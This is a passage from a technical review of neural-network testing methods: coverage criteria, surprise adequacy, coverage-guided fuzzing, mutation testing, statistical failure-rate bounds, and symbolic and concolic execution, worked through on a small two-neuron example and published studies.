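| Input | h1, h2 | Neuron coverage | 4-section coverage | Boundary coverage | Distance to nearest stored pattern |
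|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 0% | none stored yet |
| (0.6, 0) | 0.6, 0.6 | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0.14, discard |
| (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0.71, keep |
| (1, 1) | 2, 0 | 100% | 62.5% | 25% | 1.41, keep |

The first input reaches full neuron coverage and satisfies Q. The last two inputs violate Q. A fuzzer guided by neuron coverage would still record them as failures if it happened to try them, but it would not have kept any mutants that might lead to them, because no mutant could add coverage after the first input.

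Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, object that counting neurons conveys little about any single input. They measure how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data, which they call its surprise, and give two versions. The likelihood version places a small bell curve on the activations of every training input, averages the curves into a density f̂, and takes

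LSA(x) = −log f̂(x)

so that an input in a sparse region scores high. The distance version works only for classifiers:

DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b

Here dist_a is the distance from x to the nearest training input of the class that the network predicts for x, and dist_b is the distance from that training input to the nearest one of any other class. If dist_a is 0.3 and dist_b is 1.2, the surprise is 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. A value near 1 means that x is about as far from that training input as the training input is from the nearest other class.

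To compute surprise coverage, the tester divides the range of surprise values from 0 to an upper limit U into equal slices and measures the share of slices that contain at least one test input. The tester has to choose U because surprise has no natural maximum. A photograph of a traffic sign, for example, would have a very high surprise value for an animal classifier but would not be a useful test. The score depends on U, so scores from campaigns with different limits are not comparable.

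*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies and tabulates more than forty coverage criteria for feed-forward networks alone, including some that follow paths through several layers and some that track the connections between neurons. The next section discusses whether a higher score on any of these criteria is associated with more faults.

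### Seven criteria on the same task

Vekariya and colleagues compared seven criteria: neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage, the two kinds of surprise coverage, and two measures related to surprise, MDSC and LSCD. MDSC measures the distance from the centre of the predicted class and accounts for classes spreading more in some directions than in others. LSCD is the average distance of the test inputs from the centres of their classes.

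Averaged over the four datasets, 15,000 iterations took about 128 minutes with LSCD, 148 with likelihood-based surprise and 152 with MDSC. They took about 18.5 hours with neuron coverage and 52.5 hours with k-multisection coverage. These two criteria are slower because they inspect every neuron, and k-multisection coverage also checks each one against 1,500 sections. LSCD needs only the last layer and one centre per class.

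The runs all reached similar coverage. On CIFAR-100, the failures found under the seven criteria covered between 62% and 66% of the neurons, compared with 45% for the original test images. On all four datasets, the runs guided by LSCD reached higher neuron coverage than the runs guided by neuron coverage itself. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that a tester may as well use the criteria that take less computation.

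The seven quite different coverage criteria may have given nearly the same results because they all guide the fuzzer equally well, or because none of them guides it much and the results come mostly from the mutations. The study can't distinguish these explanations because all 84 set-ups use coverage to decide which mutants to keep, and none keeps them at random. An unguided run with the same seeds and number of iterations would have done so. The study supports choosing LSCD over k-multisection coverage, but it doesn't show that coverage guidance is better than no guidance.

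The fuzzer departs from the published definition of surprise coverage by keeping any mutant that is more surprising than its parent, even if it fills no empty slice. This may be why some coverage scores fell, since the rule does not favor mutants that would fill the lower slices. On SVHN, the original test images covered 68.6% of the slices for likelihood-based surprise, while the fuzzed failures covered between 50% and 57%.

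Vekariya and colleagues also retrained the networks on the failures, about 1.5 million images. The original networks classified 2.82% of these images correctly, and the retrained ones 80.36%. The original accuracy is so low because an image was collected only when a network misclassified it. To make the test fair, they evaluated each retrained network on failures found under criteria other than those used to find its training images. But those failures come from the same seed images and the same types of mutation, so the gain shows only that the networks learned to cope with these distortions of these pictures. It doesn't show how well they would classify new pictures in fog.

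The same problem affects the check that retraining did no harm. Accuracy on the original test images fell by 0.37 points on average, but rose by more than three points on CIFAR-100. The fuzzer used those test images as seeds, so the network was retrained on altered copies of them with their correct labels, and this alone would be expected to raise accuracy. A clean check would have needed images that the fuzzer never used.

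The choice of seeds affected retraining more than the choice of criterion did. Networks retrained on failures from the TensorFuzz rule, which draws on few seeds, lost an average of 21 points of accuracy on the original images, and nearly 43 on CIFAR-100.

### Running the loop in batches

A graphics processor can run a network on a hundred inputs in little more time than on one. Odena and Goodfellow, and Xie and colleagues, already fed mutants to the network in batches, but parts of their loops still handled one input at a time. Zhang and Sui turned the whole loop, from picking seeds to updating coverage, into operations on blocks of numbers. Each row of a block can have its own property with its own limits.

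They also use the property to set the size of each mutation. If input d may range from l_d to u_d, its step is s · (u_d − l_d), with s typically 0.1. A fixed step suits images whose pixels may all vary by the same amount, but it works poorly when one input may vary a hundred times as much as another.

The fuzzer gives an input 10 points for new coverage and 100 for breaking the property, then picks inputs in proportion to their points. Failing inputs go back into the corpus with these high scores, so the search concentrates near failures it has already found. Vekariya and colleagues instead remove failing inputs from the corpus.

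Zhang and Sui tested the method on more than 400 robustness properties for six image classifiers. For comparison, they wrote a sequential version that handles one input per iteration, because DeepHunter has no official public code.

| Benchmark | Inputs per second, sequential | Inputs per second, batch | Violations, sequential | Violations, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
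| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

The batch version spent 60 seconds on each network and the sequential one 60 seconds on each property. The large gain in speed has an obvious cause, but the gain in violations is harder to judge. On TinyImageNet, the batch version was forty times as fast but found only one and a half times as many violations. On traffic signs, the paper also reports how many more violations the batch version had found after an hour. Subtracting that lead from the batch total gives about 40,600 violations for the sequential version, twice the number in the table, which would make the batch version's advantage less than two to one.

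The times to the first violation also look odd. The sequential version took 60.12, 60.14 and 60.18 seconds on the three benchmarks, while the batch version took between 0.06 and 1.2 seconds. A fivefold difference in speed on traffic signs cannot explain the gap between 0.06 seconds and a minute. All three sequential times are just over the one-minute limit for a single property, which suggests that this version reported violations only after the first property's time ran out.

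The total number of violations is the wrong figure for an assessor, since one counterexample is enough to show that a property fails, and a fuzzer that returns to its failures will collect thousands of near-copies. The 75,208 violations on traffic signs concern at most 45 properties. It would be more useful to know how many of the 45 failed and which had no violations found.

Fitting the step size to each input produced 2% to 9% more violations than using one average step for all inputs. The benchmarks were image robustness properties, in which the allowed change hardly differs between inputs, so a network with different kinds of input, such as those of ACAS Xu, would be a better test.

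### What a clean campaign certifies

If the oracle is right, a failure found by a fuzzer is solid evidence, because anyone can rerun the saved input and reproduce it. The fuzzer also tests the program as it runs, including its rounding errors, which Odena and Goodfellow count as an advantage over proofs about idealised networks. A campaign that finds no failures certifies only that the inputs it tried passed the oracle on that version of the program. Zhang and Sui say that their method "cannot certify safety".

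Random testing can do a little better, because it supports a statement about probability. Property Q fails wherever y exceeds 1.9. Within the square, this happens in a strip along the right-hand edge with an area of 0.0975 and in two triangles at its ends with an area of 0.0025 each, which together cover 0.1025 out of 4, or 2.56% of the square. One uniformly random test misses this region with probability 0.9744, so 100 independent tests would show no violation of the false property with probability 0.9744^100, about 7.5%.

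The same calculation run backwards gives a bound. Suppose that the network fails on an unknown share p of the inputs it will meet, and that n tests, drawn independently from those same inputs, all pass. The probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Hence

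p ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean tests, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%, and after 10,000 clean tests that it is below 0.03%. Property Q's failure rate of 2.56% is just below the 100-test limit, so 100 clean tests do not rule it out. The tester would need 116 tests to bring the chance of a clean result below 5%.

The bound requires independent draws from the conditions of use, so it does not apply to a fuzzer's inputs, which are neither independent nor drawn from those conditions. For example, a fuzzer might start from the seed (−1, 0.5), change each coordinate by at most 0.1, clip to the square and keep only mutants that add neuron coverage. Every mutant then has x1 between −1 and −0.9 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6. Both neurons are off throughout that patch, so no mutant adds coverage, the corpus never grows, and the fuzzer keeps sampling the same patch.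 After 1,000 clean tests, 3/n would give a failure rate below 0.3%, but the true rate over the square is more than eight times that.

Real campaigns are less extreme but have the same defect. Vekariya and colleagues found that, under the TensorFuzz rule, all the failures came from about 7% of the seeds, so thousands of tests may amount to variations on a few hundred pictures. The error can also go the other way. A fuzzer that applies heavy fog and follows gradients towards failure tests a network much more harshly than ordinary driving does, so if it finds no failures, that is probably stronger evidence of reliability than passing the same number of ordinary tests. But nobody can quantify how much stronger without knowing how the fuzzer's inputs relate to the ones the network will meet in service. For the same reason, the share of mutants that fail does not estimate how often the network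 will fail in service.

An assessor who needs a failure rate should therefore draw a separate random sample of inputs from the conditions of use and label it. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand, the sample must contain about 3,000 inputs, and the network must pass on all of them. A claim of fewer than one in a million requires about three million inputs, which few projects can afford to label. If the developers retrain the network after the test, even to repair a fault that the fuzzer found, the assessor must repeat the whole test, with a new sample if the developers trained on the old one.

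## What a coverage score says about correctness

Programmers measure code coverage because a test cannot expose a fault in a line that it never runs. Suppose a payroll program divides by the number of days worked, but only for part-time staff. If every test uses a full-time employee, the program passes them all and then crashes on the first part-timer who worked no days. A coverage report would have listed the untested branch. High coverage is less informative than a gap in coverage, because a test could run that branch with ten days worked and miss the crash.

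Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, explain that testers aim for high coverage because developers find and fix more bugs as they write tests to raise it, so the software steadily improves. Yan and colleagues regard this as largely confirmed for ordinary programs. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, are less sure, and cite earlier work that found no strong correlation between code coverage and a test suite's ability to detect faults.

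### Why the argument weakens for networks

Part of the argument carries over to neural networks. If a ReLU neuron is off for every test input, it always passes on zero, so the weights that multiply its output could have any value without changing a test result. In the running example, the inputs (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.75) never turn on the second neuron, so they would give the same outputs if the last line of the network were y = h1 + 100·h2. Neuron coverage for these inputs is 50%, which correctly reflects that they leave the second neuron's output weight untested.

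A score of 100% means much less. In the running example, the single input (0.5, 0) reaches 100% without breaking Property Q (y ≤ 1.9). A stricter tester might require all four activation patterns. The inputs (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0) cover them, with outputs of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, none of which breaks Q. The input (1, 0) breaks Q, although it has the same pattern as (0.5, 0). When both neurons are on, y = 2·x1, so Q fails only where x1 exceeds 0.95.

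Choosing tests by pattern barely improves the chance of finding this failure. Each pattern fills a quarter of the square. Testing one random input from each pattern has an 89.8% chance of missing every violation of Q, compared with 90.1% for testing four random inputs from the whole square.

Yan and colleagues trace the difference to what the two kinds of coverage count. Running a new statement usually exercises new functionality, but activating a new neuron may not, because the network's behaviour may depend on all the activations together rather than on which individual neurons are on. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a driving network with one neuron that responds to vehicles and another that responds to stop signs. A single picture with a vehicle and a stop sign covers both neurons, so a tester can cover them without ever trying a stop sign on an empty road.

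Neuron coverage also doesn't measure whether the outputs are right, because its formula includes no labels and no property. The four inputs above get the same score whether the tester is checking P, which is true, or Q, which is false. The input (1, 0) alone scores 100% and violates Q.

People who quote coverage scores often conflate three claims: that a network tested to a high score is more likely to be correct, that of two test sets, the one with the higher score is better, and that rewarding coverage helps a search find failures. The evidence for the first claim is much weaker than the evidence for the other two.

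### Coverage and the quality of the network

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They attacked each classifier with three methods that make small changes to an image until the network misclassifies it. They then retrained each classifier once per attack, adding that attack's images to the training data. This gave 100 networks, including the original 25.

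Dong and colleagues computed eight coverage criteria, two robustness measures and 15 attack and defence measures for every network. They compared the measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which checks, for every pair of networks, whether two measures put the pair in the same order. The correlation is +1 if the orders always match, −1 if they never match, and near 0 if the measures are unrelated. They found only limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and concluded that improving coverage does not help improve robustness.

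The robustness measures are rough, which could hide a real relationship. One, the Lipschitz constant, limits how far the output can move when the input moves by a given amount. Dong and colleagues compute it for simple networks by multiplying one constant per layer, which can overstate the true sensitivity. In the running example each layer's constant is 2, so the product is 4, but the output never moves by more than twice the largest change to an input.

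Yan and colleagues used a more direct measure, a network's accuracy on images that an attacker has altered. For eight networks and three datasets, they generated test inputs with coverage-guided tools and with gradient-based attacks, then retrained the networks on them. By this measure, quality did not rise steadily with coverage. Networks retrained on the coverage-guided inputs resisted the distortions that those tools apply but not gradient-based attacks, and the reverse held for networks retrained on gradient-based attacks. The coverage score did not indicate which type of distortion a network had learned to resist.

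Both studies concern image classifiers and deliberate attacks, so they do not rule out a link between coverage and ordinary errors. But no one has demonstrated the link that would make a coverage score evidence of correctness. A 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues still lists the correlation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

### Coverage as a way of ranking test sets

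Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether test sets with higher neuron coverage reveal more failures. They used four networks for handwritten digits, two for CIFAR-10 and two that steer a car from camera images. They built each test set by altering 100 images, balanced across the classes, with one of two standard attacks. To raise coverage, they added a term to the attack that rewards spreading activation evenly across a layer's neurons. By varying the term's weight and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets.

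Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Both strong positive correlations came from the same ten-layer digit network under the same attack, with 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2 and 0.75 at 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for that network and attack was −0.67, so its sign depended on a setting the tester picks.

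The experiment's design may exaggerate the harm from coverage. An attack that must also spread the activations has less freedom to fool the network, and the average success rate fell from 65% without the term that rewards spreading to 35% at its highest weight. This trade-off alone would produce negative correlations, even if high coverage reached another way did no harm. However, coverage also had no strong positive correlation with failures on images from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a similar tool for driving networks. Many of those images had turned completely white but kept their original labels.

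A higher coverage score can come with a worse test set. In a further experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues altered 300 correctly classified digits, 30 of each kind, to raise coverage. The score rose by about 40%, but the altered set exercised a narrower range of outputs because the network now classified 45% of the images as an 8. Images of an 8 activate more neurons than those of most other digits, so pushing images towards an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

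#### Language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran similar tests on language models, including BERT, T5 and the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of the set. The first had small changes, such as "Htow" for "How", that left the model's answer unchanged, while the second had changes, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", that made the answer wrong. If coverage responds to errors, adding the second copy should raise it much more than adding the first.

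Coverage rose only slightly more with the harmful changes than with the harmless ones. For Llama-type models, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the harmful changes and by 21.6 with the harmless ones. Across all criteria and models, the average difference was about 0.3 points. It was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons where the score could change, so it is probably real, but it is far too small to distinguish a set full of failures from a set without any. In some other cases the score could not change, as with BERT, which had already reached 100% neuron coverage on the original texts at a threshold of 0.25.

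Coverage did better at detecting a lack of variety. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from that class, and 2,500 texts from each of two classes. On Llama-2, boundary coverage was 31.3%, 32.7% and 45.0%, so adding a second class raised it much more than adding texts from the same class. The expected order held in 30 of 33 cases. The researchers also compared 5,000 different texts with sets made by slightly altering a few of them, and the criteria produced the expected order in about four cases out of five.

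An assessor can use this result to notice that a test set lacks a whole category of input. Counting the labels would easily reveal a missing class, though, so coverage is more useful for gaps that the labels do not show, such as a lack of night-time pictures. The study did not test for such gaps. Its models all date from 2023 or earlier and performed narrow tasks such as sorting news stories, translating and summarising.

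#### Criteria that look at whole layers

Defenders of coverage reply that the early criteria were too crude. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a good criterion. Among other things, it should treat activations as continuous values, take account of correlations between neurons, and need no settings. They then proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), the only criterion in their comparison that meets all eight. For a layer of m neurons, it is

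NLC = (1/m²) · Σ_i Σ_j |cov(n_i, n_j)|

where cov(n_i, n_j) is the covariance of two neurons over the test set, a measure of how far they vary together. When i and j are the same neuron, it is that neuron's variance. The score for the network is the sum over its layers.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. In the running example, the tests (0.9, 0.9) and (0.9, −0.9) both satisfy Q and give hidden values of (1.8, 0) and (0, 1.8), for a score of 0.81 on that layer. Adding (1, 0), which exposes the fault by violating Q, puts a point between those two hidden points and lowers the score to 0.54.

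Yuan and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If (1, 0) comes last, it is discarded and the score stays at 0.81. If it comes first, all three tests count and the score ends at 0.54. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times for each of three networks on two datasets. The lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below it on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They also found that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total, so the score reflects little of what happens in the other layers. The score also has no upper limit, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

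Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, had earlier proposed a rival criterion, surprise coverage, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The critics do not dispute that the score might help to steer a search, and they consider the original study's experiments on that use properly designed.

Surprise-based criteria are more plausibly linked to errors, because networks tend to be less reliable on inputs unlike their training data. Suppose again that the training data for the running example came from the square between −0.8 and 0.8. The output never exceeds 1.6 there, so every input that violates Q produces activations at least 0.21 away from any produced by the training data. A tester who looks for surprising inputs is therefore searching where the violations are. But if the limit were y ≤ 1.5, the input (0.8, 0) would violate it without being surprising at all. Surprise can help find failures in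 unfamiliar regions, but not mistakes that the network learned from its training data.

Latent space class dispersion (LSCD) has similar support. Vekariya and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it was effective at judging the quality of datasets under various fault conditions. But the objection about falling scores applies to LSCD too, because it averages distances from the class centres and so falls whenever a tester adds an input that lies closer to its centre than the others do.

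### Mutation testing

Researchers need a measure other than coverage to judge whether one test set is better than another. Yuan and colleagues used orderings they considered obvious, such as that 10,000 real test images should score higher than 1,000 images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers. Only their own criterion ranked these two sets as expected, which they took as evidence in its favour. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reply that the altered images are not necessarily the weaker set, because they lie closer to the boundaries between classes, where faults may well show up.

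Kim, Humbatova and colleagues used mutation testing to check whether the altered images were worse than ordinary test images at exposing faults. In mutation testing, a tester plants one fault in each of many copies of a program, then counts how many of these copies, called mutants, the test set can tell apart from the original. For networks, the planted faults imitate common developer mistakes, such as badly chosen training settings. The researchers made 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 classifier with a tool called DeepCrime. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them and the altered images 46. A difference of two mutants doesn't show that the altered images are better, but it refutes the assumption that they must be worse.

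Mutation testing measures whether tests detect faults, which is closer to what a tester wants to know than coverage is. It still depends on the planted faults resembling real ones, and it does not show that the original network is correct. In the running example, the input (0.5, 0.25) gives h1 = 0.75, h2 = 0.25 and y = 1. Raising any one of the network's six weights by 0.1 changes that output, so this one test detects every such mutant and achieves a perfect mutation score. The test also satisfies Q. But the fault that matters is in the original network, so comparing mutants with the original cannot reveal it.

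### Coverage as a guide for the search

The claim that coverage helps to find failures has the most support, although several early demonstrations combined coverage with another search objective. DeepXplore, for example, also rewards disagreement between networks. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li and colleagues argue that high-coverage testing finds failures more because its search is designed to fool the network than because of coverage. The finer coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour into small cells. In the paper's preliminary experiments, inputs that fool the network appeared throughout these cells, while natural inputs were sparse. A search that tries to fool the network will therefore find failures in whichever cells it visits.

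A fair test needs an unguided run with the same mutations, which Ren and colleagues included but Vekariya and colleagues did not. Ren and colleagues started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 mutants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided runs kept a mutant for further changes if it raised coverage.

| Guidance | Mutants that fooled the classifier, out of 10,000 | Time in seconds |
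|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not reported |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 |

Neuron coverage made no detectable difference. Its gain was 15 failures in 10,000 attempts, but two runs of the same method could easily differ by 50, even if the attempts were independent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the larger gains from the other criteria. The pattern was similar on translation and summarising, where unguided mutation lowered the quality score of the outputs by 7.11%. Mutation guided by all three criteria lowered it by 10.65% but took more than two hours.

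These results do not isolate the effect of coverage. By Ren and colleagues' description, the unguided run mutated only the starting texts, so, as with TensorFuzz, the gain may come from keeping mutants to mutate further, whether or not coverage is used to choose them. A text with five altered words is more likely to fool a classifier than a text with one, and more likely to have changed its meaning. The figures fit this explanation, since neuron coverage, which would keep few mutants, gained almost nothing, while the combined rule, which keeps a mutant if any of three scores rises, gained the most. A run that kept the same number of mutants at random would show whether coverage itself contributes.

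The unguided run also saved time by not computing coverage. It might have closed some of the gap if it had used that time to try more mutants, but we can't tell how much without its running time. Gradient-based attacks are a stronger way to find small changes that fool an image classifier. Yan and colleagues found that these attacks needed smaller and less visible changes than the coverage-guided tools, and that the inputs the attacks found did not necessarily raise coverage.

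### Questions to ask about a coverage figure

A safety document may state that "testing achieved 95% neuron coverage". Before giving the figure any weight, a reader should ask the following questions.

- Which criterion and which settings produced it? On a five-layer digit network, Harel-Canada and colleagues measured 96% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, 61% at 0.2, 15% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.75, all with the same images.
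- What does an ordinary test set score on the same network? Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 MNIST test images through three digit networks and got 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%. A score of 80% would be a clear advance on the first network and a step back on the third.
- How did the testers decide whether each output was right, and how many were wrong? Coverage is the same either way, so the document should give the number of failures next to the score.
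- Where did the inputs come from? If a tool generated them, someone should have checked a sample for blank or unreadable pictures and for a bias towards one class.
- How many failures did an unguided search find in the same time? Without this comparison, the document cannot credit coverage with the failures that the guided search found.
- Which version of the network does the score describe? A score from before the last round of retraining describes a different network.
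- What does the document conclude from the score? It may reasonably say that an earlier test set left many neurons inactive and that the testers added inputs to reach them. If it says that the network is unlikely to fail, the reader should ask for the labelled random sample behind that claim. If it says that the network cannot fail on a stated set of inputs, the reader should ask for the proof.

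## Symbolic execution and concolic testing of a network

A fuzzer is unlikely to find a failure that only one input in billions triggers. This program, in which x is a 32-bit whole number, has such a failure:

```
t = 3*x + 7
if t == 1000:
    crash()
```

A random test has about one chance in four billion of causing the crash. Coverage doesn't guide the search toward the crashing input, because x = 330 takes the same branch as x = 5. Symbolic execution leaves x as an unknown, so t becomes the expression 3x + 7. At the if-statement, it follows both branches and records the condition for taking each. The path condition for the crash is 3x + 7 = 1000, and a constraint solver returns x = 331. Every other x avoids the crash, so the analysis also shows that 331 is the only crashing input.

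The usual tool for this step is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. It takes a set of logical and arithmetic constraints and either returns values that satisfy them or reports that none exist. It may run out of time on hard constraints.

### The four paths of the small network

A path through a ReLU network is an activation pattern, which specifies whether each neuron passes on its sum unchanged or returns zero. On any one path, the network computes only weighted sums of weighted sums, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The path condition is a list of linear inequalities, one per neuron, and solvers handle such constraints well.

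The running example, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2, has four paths. To test a property, the tester adds its negation (y > 1.9 for Property Q, y > 2.5 for Property P) to each path condition.

| Neurons on | Path condition | Output | Solution with y > 1.9 | Solution with y > 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | x1 + x2 > 0, x1 − x2 > 0 | 2·x1 | (0.96, 0) | none |
| only h1 | x1 + x2 > 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | (0.95, 1) | none |
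| only h2 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 > 0 | x1 − x2 | (0.95, −1) | none |
| neither | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | none | none |

On the first path, the solver returns a point with x1 above 0.95, such as (0.96, 0). The four tests that covered every pattern in the previous section included a point on this path, (0.5, 0), but it satisfied Q. Unlike a test, the solver checks every point on the path.

The last column proves Property P. Every point of the square satisfies exactly one of the four path conditions, and none of the four corresponding regions contains a point with y above 2.5. For example, y can exceed 2.5 on the first path only if x1 is above 1.25, which is outside the square. In general, if a solver rules out a violation on every feasible path, the property holds for the whole input set.

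### How many paths there are

A network with n unstable neurons, those that are on for some allowed inputs and off for others, has up to 2^n paths. Thirty such neurons allow just over a billion paths. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network would allow about 2 × 10^90 if they were all unstable.

A small input set can reduce the number of paths by making many neurons stable. If x1 stays between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, both neurons of the running example are always on, and only one path remains. Many patterns may also be contradictory, which rules out their paths. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches along a straight line, and ten lines cut the plane into at most 56 regions, far fewer than the 1,024 patterns of ten neurons. This saving shrinks as the number of inputs grows, and in a layer with no more neurons than inputs, every pattern may be feasible. Verifiers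 that split on neurons, which the next section describes, have the same worst case but can discard many patterns at once.

Testers mostly keep the number of paths down by letting only a few inputs vary. If only one pixel of an image can change, the image can only move along a line. Ten neurons in the first layer can switch at no more than ten points on that line, which divides it into at most 11 segments. The next layer can split each segment into at most 11 pieces, so three layers of ten neurons give at most 11^3 = 1,331 paths.

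### Starting from a concrete run

Concolic testing (the name combines "concrete" and "symbolic") finds paths by running the program. It records the branch conditions along the path one input follows, then negates one of them and keeps those before it. The solver finds a new input that satisfies these conditions, and the tester runs it in the same way.

In the running example, the first run uses the seed (−1, 0.5) and records x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Negating the first condition gives x1 + x2 > 0, for which the solver might return (0, 0.5). Keeping the first and negating the second might give (0, −0.5). Negating the second condition from the run on (0, 0.5) requires both neurons to be on, and the solver might return (0.5, 0). These three solver calls reach every remaining path, starting from a seed where the gradient is zero and a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage was stuck.

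None of these inputs violates Q. The solver had to satisfy only the path conditions, and it returned the first point it found. To find the fault, the tester must add y > 1.9 to the query. The systems below differ in whether they add such a condition, which affects what their results certify.

### One image, one path, one pixel

DeepCheck, a tool by Gopinath and colleagues, adds the condition that another class must get the highest score. It stays on the path of the original image, makes one or two pixels unknown, and uses the solver Z3 to search for values that meet this condition. Even with one unknown, the raw path condition was so long that it was hard to solve. DeepCheck therefore simplifies it during the run by storing the coefficient of each input for every neuron.

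The network had 784 inputs followed by four layers of ten neurons, and it classified 92% of digits correctly, a weak score for this task. Gopinath and colleagues took ten training images, one of each digit, and tested all 784 pixels in each. Every image had at least one pixel that could change the class on its own. The images of a 2, a 3 and a 6 each had one such pixel, while the 7 had the most, with 47.

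The coefficients also help choose which pixels to change. On a fixed path, a pixel's coefficient is exactly how much the score changes per unit of that pixel. Gopinath and colleagues ranked the pixels by coefficient times pixel value. For every image, the top 21 pixels included one that could change the class, while a scan from the top-left corner took up to 516 attempts. For nine of the ten images, some pair among the top four pixels could also change the class.

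Ten images on a weak network provide little evidence about networks in general. Because the search is restricted to the original path, a failed search also rules out very little. In the running example, y is zero along the whole path of the seed (−1, 0.5), so a search from that seed would correctly report no violation of Q on that path, although Q fails on the other three.

Several members of the same group later reused Symbolic PathFinder, an existing tool for Java programs. In *NEUROSPF*, Usman, Noller and colleagues (2021) translated networks into Java so that this tool could run them. With one pixel allowed to vary, the search took 54 seconds to find that raising it from 0 to 218 made the network classify an 8 as a 9. The translated networks run slowly even without a search. An ordinary library classified 100 images with a 15-layer network of 890,000 parameters in 0.1 seconds, while NEUROSPF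 took 1,908 seconds. Usman and colleagues expect that making all the inputs symbolic "will likely not scale".

### Solving for coverage targets

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepConcolic, a tool that uses a solver to reach coverage targets. For neuron coverage, each target is a neuron that no test has yet switched on. The tool runs the existing tests and picks the one that brings a target neuron closest to switching on, together with that neuron. To compare neurons in different layers, it rescales their input sums by a constant for each layer. It then writes a linear program that minimises the distance from the original test, under linear constraints that switch the chosen neuron on and keep the same neurons on and off in all earlier layers.

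Suppose the only test of the running example is (0, 0.5), which leaves h2 off. Switching h2 on requires x1 − x2 to rise from −0.5 to at least zero, because DeepConcolic counts a neuron as on even when its sum is exactly zero. The nearest point that achieves this is (0.25, 0.25). The two tests together cover both neurons, but neither violates Q, because the linear program contains no condition on the final output. DeepConcolic compares each test's class with that of the nearest labelled image only after it has generated its tests.

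Sun and colleagues ran DeepConcolic for up to 12 hours on a 24-core machine. The rows below show neuron coverage starting from a single random image, for DeepConcolic with each of two distance metrics and for DeepXplore as a range over three settings.

| Images | DeepConcolic, largest change to a pixel | DeepConcolic, number of changed pixels | DeepXplore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.6% | 95.9% | 80.8–82.7% |
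| CIFAR-10 photographs | 85.0% | 98.6% | 77.6–83.3% |

DeepXplore finished in seconds. The comparison also measures coverage, which is a poor guide to failures, as discussed in the previous section, and it does not count the failures each tool found. The choice of distance measure mattered at least as much as the coverage score. When DeepConcolic aimed at neuron coverage, 13.9% of its digit tests changed class with a small change under the first distance measure, but only 0.5% did under the second. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 0.8% under the first and 5.6% under the second.

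Precision is the tool's clearest advantage. Because it minimises the distance from the original image, it found misclassified images that differed by one brightness step in 255 or in a single pixel, the smallest changes possible. But solving was slow. For the more demanding criteria, Sun and colleagues tested only some of the neurons, and they left out one set of results because the symbolic step took too long.

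DeepConcolic also searches for pairs of nearby inputs with very different outputs. For one digit image, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 3.23 among a million random pairs, while DeepConcolic reached 10.38. This part of the tool repeatedly moves the inputs and keeps any improvement, without solving path conditions. The result is therefore evidence for directed search over random sampling, but not for symbolic execution.

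### Networks with tanh, softmax and attention

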